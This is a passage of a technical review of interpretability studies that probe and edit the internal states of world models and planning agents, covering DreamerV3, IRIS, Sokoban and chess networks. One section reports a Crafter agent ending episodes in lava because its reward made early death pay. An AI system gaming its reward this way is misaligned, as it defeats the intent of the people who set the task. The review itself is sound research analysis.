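| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

In Breakout, the paddle's position and the score can be read almost perfectly from raw pixels, so the probes' success on these two variables shows nothing about what the world models compute. The same could be true of the opponent's paddle in Pong, which is also a plain bar moving along a line, but Zhang reports the controls only for Breakout.

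The ball is a better test, because the raw-pixel probe failed to find it. But the ball is visible on the screen, so the pixels must contain its position, and the probe may have failed because it had too little data. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, while each round of training used about 8,000 frames. A regression with more weights than examples can fit its training frames and still fail on new ones. The shuffled-label scores also suggest overfitting, since a probe that had learned nothing would score about 0, not −0.5. The safest conclusion is that both world models put the ball's position into a form that a linear probe can read easily.

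In IRIS, probes can recover the ball's horizontal position from the image encoder alone, before the transformer makes any predictions, with an R² of 0.83. The best transformer layer raises this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the encoder represents where objects are and the transformer represents how they move. None of the probes were trained to predict the ball's velocity, so they did not test the claim about the transformer.

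In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. This is compatible with the faulty Pong games that Lu and colleagues saw DIAMOND generate, because a model can encode the ball accurately from a real frame and still fail to track objects over a long rollout.

### Why larger edits change predictions more

To test whether IRIS uses what the probes read, Zhang edited the hidden state at layer 5 in Breakout:

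h′ = h + αŵ

Here ŵ is a unit vector in the direction of the probe's weights, and α is the size of the edit. Zhang measured how much the edit changed the model's prediction, using the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit. The divergence rose with α, and the correlation was 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

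That correlation is weak evidence, because pushing a network's state further in almost any direction tends to change its output more. The KL divergence is zero when α is zero and can never be negative, so for small edits it grows roughly as

KL ≈ kα²

where k depends on how sensitive the prediction is to that direction. If the values of α are spread evenly upwards from zero, the correlation between α and α² is √(15/16), or about 0.97, whatever the value of k. A direction unrelated to the ball could therefore produce the same correlation that Zhang found.

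The size of the effect is more informative. At α = 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. But Zhang describes no edits in random directions, so it is unclear whether either figure is larger than a random edit of the same length would produce. The KL divergence also does not show whether the prediction changed correctly. If an edit moves the ball to the right, the predicted ball should move right too, but a different change could produce the same KL divergence.

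A separate test replaced one image token at a time. Replacing a token that covered part of the score and bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. The size of the effect correlated moderately with the ball's distance in Breakout (about 0.56) and hardly at all in Pong (0.13).

Zhang does not report editing the opponent's paddle and did not measure any agent's actions. In IRIS, an edit at layer 5 could not change the agent's next move in the real game anyway, because the policy acts on reconstructed images, not the transformer's hidden state. The edit could affect behaviour only by changing the imagined games in which the policy trains.

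### A recurrent state that tracks recent errors

In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) asked whether the recurrent state h, an input to DreamerV3's actor, records how badly the model has been predicting recently. An agent could use such a record to act more cautiously when its model is unreliable.

The study trained a small DreamerV3, with 256 numbers in h, on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum) and moving an arm to a target (Reacher). The model's surprise at each step is the KL divergence between the codes it predicted from h alone and those it computed from h and the new observation. The study also trained a linear probe to predict from h whether the surprise was above its median.

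Such a probe might only detect how surprising the current step is. To check this, Aadithiyan pooled 10,000 ordinary states with noisy versions of them and sorted the pool into ten bands of similar surprise. Within each band, Aadithiyan compared the 30 per cent of states with the lowest reconstruction error and the 30 per cent with the highest. The two groups had almost the same average surprise, 22.9 and 23.9 nats, but their reconstruction errors differed ninefold.

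The result is an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random state from one group a higher score than a random state from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. In Cartpole, the probe scored 0.72, while disagreement among five separately trained models, a common measure of unfamiliarity, scored 0.55. The abstract calls the 0.55 below chance, but it is slightly above. When the task was instead to detect unfamiliar inputs, disagreement scored 0.97 and the probe scored 0.49.

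The probe's output closely follows a running count of surprising steps:

Cₜ = Σᵢ 0.95ⁱ × 1[surprise at step t − i is above the median]

The bracket counts 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is not, so each surprising step adds to the count and loses half its weight after about 13 steps. In Cartpole, this count explains 80 per cent of the variation in the probe's score, while the current surprise explains only 52 per cent. The results were much less consistent in the other tasks:

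| Task | Variation in probe score explained by C | Matched test, average AUROC | Correlation of C with reconstruction error within bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80% | 0.72 (5 seeds) | +0.39 |
| Reacher | 26% | 0.65 (4 seeds) | −0.09 |
| Pendulum | 86% | 0.40 (4 seeds) | −0.12 |

A seed is a separate training run from a new random start. All four Pendulum runs scored below 0.5, from 0.32 to just under 0.50, while the Reacher runs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Aadithiyan argues that the matched test rewarded the wrong answer in Pendulum because states with higher reconstruction errors tended to have fewer recent surprises (the negative correlation in the last column). But the correlation was almost as negative in Reacher, where the probe still scored above 0.5, so it can't fully explain the Pendulum scores.

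Aadithiyan also used the probe to decide when to check a real observation instead of continuing to imagine. With checks allowed on 30 per cent of steps, the probe caught 27 percentage points more of the highly surprising events in Reacher than a threshold on the previous step's surprise. It made no reliable difference in Cartpole and did 3 points worse in Pendulum.

### Removing a direction from its own probe

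Aadithiyan then removed the direction associated with recent errors from h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v is a vector of length 1 along that direction. Over 600 states, the edit lowered the probe's score by 0.586 on average. Removing each of 50 random directions changed it by an average of only 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.026. The study takes this as evidence that the direction is "causally load-bearing".

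But a linear probe's score would fall like this even if the rest of the network did not use the direction. The probe computes w · h + b and converts the result into a probability. If v points along the weights w, subtracting the component of h along v gives an edited state h′ for which w · h′ is zero, whatever h was.

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (2, 1). The probe computes 10 − 5 = 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3 per cent. The edit removes the component of h along v = (0.6, 0.8), which changes h to (0.8, −0.6). The probe then computes 2.4 − 2.4 − 5 = −5, or 0.7 per cent. This calculation does not involve the world model. A random direction in 256 dimensions is nearly at right angles to w, so removing it barely changes the score. Fifty random directions are a good control, but they don't help when the outcome is the score of the probe that supplied v.

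Two other edits have the same weakness. The first replaced the component along v with the value from a different real state, which keeps the edited state more natural, and lowered the score by 0.761. But that value came from a state with the opposite level of recent error, so the edit also set the quantity that the probe measures. The second edit removed v, which flipped 82 per cent of decisions about whether to check reality, compared with 25 per cent for random directions. Those decisions came from a threshold on the probe's score, not from the agent's actor.

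The later effects of the edit are more informative. When the model continued from the edited state, 81 per cent of the initial change in the probe's score remained after one step, 60 per cent after five and 50 per cent after ten. The recurrent network must have carried the change forward, but it may not have used the change for anything.

Aadithiyan also measured how far the imagined future drifted from the real one and how well the decoder reconstructed the next observation, neither of which depends on the probe. Removing v had no clearer effect on either than removing a random direction. In all five separately trained Cartpole models, the edit lowered the probe's score more than random edits did, and in three it also changed the checking decisions more. Next-step prediction error did not clearly change in any of the five.

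The study does not test whether an actor uses the signal. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove v and compare the actor's action probabilities before and after. The states also came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, which would seldom bring the pole upright, so they probably include few of the situations that a skilled agent encounters.

In Cartpole, the signal correlated at about 0.48 with how much the model overestimated imagined rewards, so it could also help during training. When Aadithiyan tried to correct value estimates with it, giving less weight to those from unreliable states made the estimates worse, and stopping unreliable rollouts early made no consistent difference.

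### Edits that must produce a particular future

An edit to a world model is more convincing if it produces a specified sequence of events. Liu and Chen required a single edit to their model of two colliding objects to produce the right motion for 12 steps. Zhang only required edits to change the next prediction by some amount.

Their method calculates the edit from the current positions and velocities and the requested change in velocity, without using the latent state that the model would have had after a real change. To find useful directions, they compared latent states from pairs of training examples that differed in only one velocity. They then tried edits restricted to between 1 and 32 of the main directions. One or two directions were not enough, and four were the fewest that passed.

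Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and applied it to three newly trained models. Two passed both with and without collisions. The third passed with collisions but met the full standard in only 71 per cent of the collision-free cases. After one step, only about 2 to 3 per cent of the edit's influence stayed in the original four directions, and the rest had spread through the latent state. Someone who monitored only those directions could wrongly conclude that the edit had faded.

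The position edits failed, even though moving an object by up to 0.20 units passed the basic accuracy test in all three models. Making no edit and making a random edit also passed, so a correct-looking rollout is not enough to show that an edit worked.

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how long edits last in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. They let each model predict four steps, edited its state once, and scored the next eight predicted images. As a best case, they inserted the state the model would compute from the real image. This improved the later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, but the average later gain was smaller than the immediate gain in six of them.

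They also tested ten methods that worked out the correction without seeing the model's state for the real image. In the survival game Crafter, the best of these improved DreamerV3's later accuracy on map tiles by 0.32 percentage points, compared with 1.24 for the best case. Across all the models and tasks, 25 of 90 combinations helped on the data used to select the settings but did harm on new data. The methods learned from only 15 to 36 examples per task, so more data might improve them.

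The most useful result for editing a hazard in DreamerV3 comes from Yao and colleagues, who undid part of their edit one step later and observed what remained of its effect. Resetting the discrete codes z left most of the later effect intact, while resetting the recurrent state h removed it. An edit to z can therefore start a change, but the change lasts only if it enters h.

The original plan was to track the ball in Breakout, but a detector found it in none of DreamerV3's 1,992 predicted frames. The detector found the ball in 86 per cent of DIAMOND's frames and 5 per cent of STORM's, although the STORM model came from an interrupted training run.

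### Variables that are readable but move the wrong way

A model can also represent a variable's current value correctly but predict the wrong effect of an action on it. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested this on a simulated running cheetah with LeWorldModel, which learns from video without rewards. Vakalis made the same brief changes to the motor commands in the simulator and in the model, then compared their effects on the cheetah's speed five steps later.

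Probes could read the current speed from real states with an R² of about 0.6 and could detect some of the actions' real effects. For the effects the model imagined, R² was between −3.4 and −6.3, much worse than predicting no effect. The latent state as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, but the part that encoded speed changed too much and in almost entirely the wrong direction. Five versions of a second model, PreJEPA, did less badly, but their imagined effects were still little better than predicting no effect.

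A robot's latent state could give the exact distance to a wall while its world model wrongly predicted that braking would bring the wall closer. A planner that used this prediction might accelerate, so the prediction would affect the robot's action. An obstacle detector that reads the latent state would not reveal this error, because the fault would lie in how the model predicts the distance will change.

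Vakalis also compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, which plans while acting. Models with larger errors on task variables earned lower returns (rank correlation −0.90), even though their reward predictions were all similarly accurate. This correlation across five related models on one task doesn't establish that the errors caused the lower returns.

In DreamerV3, Vakalis could reliably read the task variable from the full probability distribution over z, but not from the sampled z, the most probable z or the recurrent state h. Since the actor receives h and a sample of z, a probe on the full distribution may find information that the actor's input does not reliably contain.

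### Health, food and water in Crafter

Resource levels suit a safety test because the right action depends on them. In Crafter, the agent loses health if its food, water or energy runs out. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced Crafter, describes a DreamerV2 agent that dug shelters to hide from zombies at night and grew plants for food. An agent could dig shelters whenever the screen gets dark, without using its health level, even though the behaviour overall looks like a response to danger and hunger.

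A limited literature search found no study that probes or edits health, food, water or inventory levels in a Dreamer-style agent's latent state. It also found no study that edits any variable in such a state and then measures the agent's action.

The closest evidence on resources comes from Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained a Crafter agent with PPO, which learns a policy and a critic without an explicit world model. They then edited the agent's observations and recorded how the critic's estimate of future reward changed.

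For water, they chose 9,473 states from shortly before the agent drank. They set health to 2 or 9 and the internal water level to 0 or 9, and either left the visible water in place or replaced it with grass. The value of having water nearby is

Δ(health, water level) = V(water in view) − V(no water in view)

where V is the critic's estimate. If the critic accounts for thirst and health together, Δ should be positive and largest when health is 2 and the water level is 0. This was true in 82 per cent of the states. A similar test with food and cows succeeded in 83 per cent of 9,692 states.

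The critic's value estimates also depended on the inventory. In 96 per cent of the states tested, the critic gave a higher value when a diamond was in view and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it than when only one or neither was present. Replacing an early inventory with a later one lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes for 89 per cent of pairs, which makes sense because the agent earns a reward for each achievement only once.

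These edits show that resource levels affect the critic's predictions, but PPO's critic influences the policy only during training and does not choose actions. Naderi and colleagues could have given the policy the same edited observations to check whether a thirsty agent was more likely to move towards water, but they did not report this test.

Naderi and colleagues' agent ended 69 per cent of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. Just before it did so, its food, water or energy was nearly always at 2 or below, although its health was still full in 57 per cent of cases. The researchers attribute this to the rewards. Each lost point of health reduces the reward by 0.1, so starving from full health brings a penalty of up to 0.9, whereas dying in lava brings none. Once few achievements remain, ending the game early can therefore give a higher total reward.

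Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not walk into lava. It also collected diamonds and ate plants more often than the first agent. The first agent therefore probably walked into lava because of its reward, not because it failed to detect the lava. The link with low resources is less certain, because resources may often be low late in a game anyway. Refilling the agent's water just before it steps into lava would test whether the shortage causes the action.

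### Edits that measure what the agent does

Researchers have measured how other kinds of agents act after an edit. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent trained on video. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking them for a tree trunk. Changing the scene revealed this dangerous error in the agent's actions without requiring access to a latent state.

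Edits inside a predictive model can also change a robot's behaviour. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) edited models that generate both future video and robot actions. They found directions that separated normal internal states from those produced by a moved camera, a different starting position for the gripper, or image noise. Correcting the states along these directions made two models more robust to the disturbances. A third model, in which normal and disturbed states were hard to separate, responded only weakly. None of the edits concerned an obstacle or another hazard.

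*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a more specific test for policies. The test edits a policy's internal state along the direction for a known task variable, checks whether the preferred action changes as the task's rules require, and compares the result with a random edit of equal length. This avoids both the circular probe score in the DreamerV3 study and the ambiguity of measuring only how much an output changes.

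The software for such an experiment partly exists. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides shared tools for reading and editing world models, with support for DreamerV3 and IRIS, but demonstrates them only on I-JEPA, an image model that has no actor.

In DreamerV3, an experimenter could train a probe for the water level in Crafter, lower that level in h, and record whether the actor becomes more likely to move towards visible water. Random edits of the same size would provide a baseline. The experimenter would also have to change the water level shown on the screen, or intervene after the encoder has processed the image. Otherwise the encoder would combine the edited h with an image showing a full water supply, and the actor might receive conflicting information about its need to drink.

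## Sokoban and chess networks that plan without a built-in model

Researchers edited IRIS, DIAMOND and DreamerV3 but did not measure what the agents did next. Others have measured the effect of such edits on the moves of two game-playing networks, one for chess and one for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle also used to test vision-language agents. Neither network has a part trained to predict the next state, and neither needs an explicit search like MuZero's to choose a move. Yet both work out moves several steps ahead, and editing these internal computations changes the moves they choose.

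### A Sokoban agent that stores its plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a type of recurrent network called DRC. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. DRC agents have outperformed MuZero in Sokoban and solve more levels when given extra time to compute. That looks like planning, but a large set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

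Bush and colleagues looked for two variables at every square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the labels came from completed episodes.

Linear probes trained on the 32 numbers in the network's state at a square did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares as input hardly improved the probes on the network's state, although it improved the raw-board probes a lot. The network therefore seems to store each part of its plan at the square concerned.

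Across a whole board, the decoded directions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In example levels, the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Some early plans sent a box down a corridor where the agent could not get behind it to push, but the agent replaced these plans within a few steps.

To test the effect of extra time, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers. Over these passes, the plan that the probes decoded predicted the agent's later behaviour increasingly well. Early in training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read both variables well.

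### Rewriting the plan

The interventions use the probes' weights, as Zhang's edits to IRIS did. For example, to make the network represent a square as "never" or "down", Bush and colleagues add the probe's weight vector for that value to the state at that square.

The experiment used two sets of 200 levels. In one set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in the other, it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Each set consists of 25 handmade designs, each in eight rotated and reflected versions. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The edit marks the squares of the short route as "never" at every step, and adds the direction that starts the long route until the agent has set off along it. The edit counts as a success only if the agent takes the long route and solves the level.

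| Layer edited | Agent walks the long path | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes. The random vectors had about the same length as the real ones, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. Some random edits evidently also push the agent off the short path, so the control is needed. The evidence is weakest for boxes in layer 1 and very clear in layer 3.

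These edits show a strong form of authority, because changing an internal variable while the board stays the same makes the agent behave as the new value predicts for a whole episode. But the variable represents the agent's own future movement, which is closer to a decision than to a fact about the world. Marking a square as "never" does not specify whether the reason is a wall, a detour or a trap.

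Edits that added only the new direction, without the "never" marks, worked less well, especially edits to the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues suggest that avoiding marked squares matters more for planning where to walk than where to push boxes. Very strong edits also failed more often, probably because they took the state outside its natural range.

### How a wall stops a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler description of the plan in another network of the same design, trained for 2 billion steps. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number per square. They inspected every channel and identified 59 that represent paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others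 cover later ones, so the network can plan two pushes that start from the same square at different times.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the number of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

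Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels on 10,000 recorded moves to make the network choose a different action. Editing the channels for box paths worked 86.3 per cent of the time, against 82.5 per cent for edits based on probes. For the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The scores for the agent's path are low partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, when these channels have no effect.

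The weights connecting the channels extend a path one square at a time. In the "box right" channel, they copy activity from a square to the square on its right, where a push to the right would take the box. The network has therefore learned part of a transition model, although nobody trained it to predict anything about the next board. When a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

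Walls enter this process as negative numbers, which the same weights spread back along the path. As a simplified example, suppose a path to the right covers three squares and ends at a wall. The squares start at 1, the wall stays at −3, and each update replaces a square's number with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour:

| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
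| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −3 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −1.75 | −2.75 | −3 |

After four updates the whole path is negative, and another route can replace it. If the wall were +3 instead, every square would stay at 1 or above and the path would remain.

Taufeeque and colleagues made this change in the real network. On a 20 × 20 level, they turned the negative numbers near one wall positive, and the planned route ran through the wall. They repeated the edit across 512 levels, in cases where a planned path had lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for the channels that hold later moves and 48.9 per cent for those that hold the next few moves. Taufeeque and colleagues expected the second figure to be lower, because negative numbers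 in those channels also help choose between routes and avoid dead ends.

Of the experiments on these agents, this one comes closest to editing an obstacle, and it shows that the network's representation of a wall strongly affects the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues did not report whether the agent then tried to push a box into the wall, but their other edits make it likely that a changed plan would change the move.

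Bush and colleagues changed the scene instead. After the first step, they added a wall across the agent's planned route, and in all five examples they show, the agent found another way. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of five examples.

### Editing a dead end

A cornered box is a different kind of hazard from a wall because the push that traps it is legal and looks like any other. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the game, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. A push that traps a box therefore brings no extra penalty when it happens, and the agent can learn to avoid it only through the rewards it later misses.

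Bush and colleagues built 200 levels around a push that can't be undone. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target seals the corridor, even though it looks like progress. The agent made this mistake in every level when it had no extra time, but solved the vast majority after standing still for a few steps.

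The agent needed more time when the corridor was longer. In a related set of levels, it solved at least half of those with a two-square corridor without extra steps, but needed three extra steps for 14-square corridors. The decoded plans suggest that this is because the agent extends its path backward from the far box, and until that path reaches the entrance, nothing in the plan conflicts with blocking the entrance. The danger is visible on the board from the start, but the agent has to move before working it out.

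Bush and colleagues could also make the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed by editing its activations instead of giving it extra time. They added either a direction for walking into the corridor to the entrance square or a direction for pushing the first box out of the way. In the middle layer, the walking edit was highly successful, while the pushing edit did no better than random vectors. In the last layer, the pushing edit did much better than the walking edit.

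This is good evidence of action-side sufficiency, because the agent can carry out the safe plan once the edit supplies it. However, the edit gives the network the solution rather than information about the danger, so it doesn't show whether the network represents a push as irreversible, or whether that information would deter the agent.

Neither group edited a representation of a dead end, and it seems nobody else has. An experimenter could start with pairs of boards that differ only in whether a corner contains a target, since pushing a box into that corner is useful on one board and can make the puzzle unsolvable on the other. They would train a probe to detect squares from which a box can never reach a target, and use a probe trained on the raw board as a control. They would then add the first probe's direction to the network's activations at a harmless square and remove it from those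 at a corner without a target. If the network uses this representation, the agent should avoid pushing a box onto the harmless square and push boxes into the corner more often. The negative values in the channels for the next few moves would be a natural place to look for the representation.

### Future moves in a chess network

Chess has an opponent, so unlike Sokoban it can show whether a network takes account of what another agent will do. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a tree search with a network that proposes moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares.

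The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that have a single winning line and that Leela's network solves but a weaker network does not. A typical line has a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move. They then made a slightly altered version of each board, for example by adding or removing one piece, choosing a change that affected Leela's preference a lot and the weaker network's very little. Finally, they copied the vector for one square from the run on the altered board into the run on the original.

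The square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important. Replacing that square's vector in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55.

One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries it from the follow-up square back to the first move's square. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy.

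*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. The follow-up is the third move, counting both sides' moves, and Cruz also tested the fifth and seventh. Replacing the vector for the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since probes identified it with low accuracy, though better than on a random network.

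Cruz also tested Leela on 609 puzzles in which it rated two first moves about equally. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as expected if it compares the two. Cruz cautions that the results can't show whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### The opponent's replies

Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the opponent's reply was much less important than that of the follow-up move. This was hard to measure because in 83 per cent of their puzzles the reply lands on the square the player has just moved to. Cruz therefore sorted the puzzles by which moves share a square. When no other move shared the reply's square, replacing that square's vector had no significant direct effect in any group, for either of the opponent's next two moves. However, probes found information about both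 replies in the network's state.

The replies are therefore available, but nobody has shown that they affect Leela's choice, though there is some indirect evidence that they do. The follow-up square had the strongest effect when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and the weakest when the follow-up landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. Cruz also points out that this kind of edit can miss information spread over several components.

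Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the weak effect. The reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles, or hiding it may not make the network rate the first move any lower. The second possibility is a problem for the test because the correct move wins against every defence, so losing information about the best defence should not lower the network's rating of that move. A measure of how far the correct move's probability falls could therefore fail to detect that the network uses the reply.

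A better test would use positions where a tempting move fails because of one reply. Suppose Leela gives a queen capture a 3 per cent probability because the opponent could answer with checkmate. An experimenter would replace the activation vectors involved in that reply with ones from a board where the mating piece is harmless. If Leela's representation of the threat affects its choice of move, the probability of the capture should rise. Neither study reports such a test.

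### When caution overrides a correct calculation

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network can compute the right line of play and still choose a different move. They converted the state after each layer into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not at the final one. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

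The look-ahead in forgotten puzzles seems to be intact. The follow-up square and the same attention head affect the odds of the correct move much as they do in solved puzzles. Probes can be used to identify the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent in solved puzzles. A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles this estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move the network ranks highest.

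Most of the forgotten solutions are aggressive. They involve a sacrifice in 87 per cent of cases, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety, which they measured with hand-written scores from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, for things such as king safety and the opponent's threats. For each layer they calculated

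preference = Σ π(m) × Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability of move m and Δc(m) is how much the move improves the score. Suppose a quiet move reduces the opponent's threats by 20 points, a sacrifice increases them by 40, and their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The preference is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2. Making the sacrifice more likely would lower it. In Leela, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the king and reduce threats.

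They then calculated which direction in the network's state would raise this preference, averaged it over ordinary positions, and pushed the state the opposite way. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. It raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, a far larger gain than random directions gave, and recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. With this change, the network solved 519 general puzzles that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved before, perhaps in some cases because the position called for caution.

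This is the most direct evidence in these chess studies that a consideration about the opponent affects the choice of move. But the edit is the same in every position and changes a general aversion to threats, so it doesn't test whether the network responds to a particular threat, such as a rook about to give checkmate. The causal tests also come from a single network, and the Stockfish scores may not match that network's own concepts exactly.

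The training objective does not seem to cause the forgetting. Leela's network learns to match the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average. They suggest that the network applies a preference that works well in ordinary games to rare positions where it doesn't. With enough search, the complete engine also finds the forgotten moves.

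In the earlier MuZero example, a strong prior kept the agent on a path that its model correctly rated as dangerous. Here, the network correctly calculates that a risky move wins, but its preference for safe moves outweighs that calculation.

### What a capable agent must encode

There may be a general reason why networks without a built-in model learn something like one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must encode a predictive model of its environment.

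The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach the kitchen, then the charger", and chooses actions to achieve it. Its success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate, for every goal with up to n stages. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

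√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues separately prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no such model.

The procedure recovers the model from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a robot tries a stiff door 99 times, returning to the same spot after each try, and the door opens with probability 0.3. For different values of r, the experimenter has the robot choose between the goal that the door opens at most r times and the goal that it opens more than r times. A perfect agent prefers "more than r" while r is 29 or less and switches to "at most r" at 30, because 30 is the median number of successes. From the switching point, the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.3 without looking inside the agent.

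Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model was accurate on average, even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

The guarantee is weak for rare hazards. With n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.072 when P is 0.3. When P is 0.01, the error is at most 0.016, which is larger than P. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without representing a one-in-a-hundred accident.

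The theorem doesn't cover permanent hazards. Its procedure repeatedly returns the agent to the same state, but a Sokoban player can't return to the position before a box got stuck. The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out such dead ends and lava that ends the episode.

The theorem also covers only transitions that matter to goals the agent can achieve. The Sokoban agent has a single goal, to finish the level, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it even in a version of the game where the player could pull boxes.

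Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other particular purpose. The robot's choices depend on the door's probability when its goal is a bet on the door, but it may ignore that probability when its goal is to fetch a cup. The procedure also doesn't identify where the network stores the probability.

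## A navigation planner with and without a collision cost

A planner that scores its rollouts with a cost function can use only the variables in that function. If the function measures only the distance left to the goal, a wall in the way doesn't affect the plan, however clearly the world model represents it. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) shows this effect in experiments that keep a simulated robot's planner the same and change what its cost function includes.

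### The robot, its world models and its planner

The robot has to cross a 10 m by 10 m arena to a goal at least 4 m away. Eight round obstacles stand still and four move at up to 0.6 m per second. All twelve start in new random places in each episode. The robot has a 32-beam lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along each beam, up to 5 m. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits an obstacle or has taken 200 steps.

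Wang trained four world models on the same recorded episodes. The Residual model adds a learned correction to a standard formula for vehicle motion, and the Pure Learned model replaces the formula with a neural network. The Ensemble averages three Residual models trained from different random starts. The RSSM is a recurrent latent model like those in the Dreamer agents.

Except for the RSSM, these models predict a state of six numbers that describe the robot's own position, heading and velocities. That state doesn't include obstacles. The RSSM computes its latent state from the lidar readings, so it could represent them.

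At every step, the planner samples 50 action sequences, each 10 steps long, and uses the world model to predict where each would take the robot. It carries out the first action of the cheapest sequence and then plans again. Apart from a small penalty on large actions, the cost of a rollout τ is

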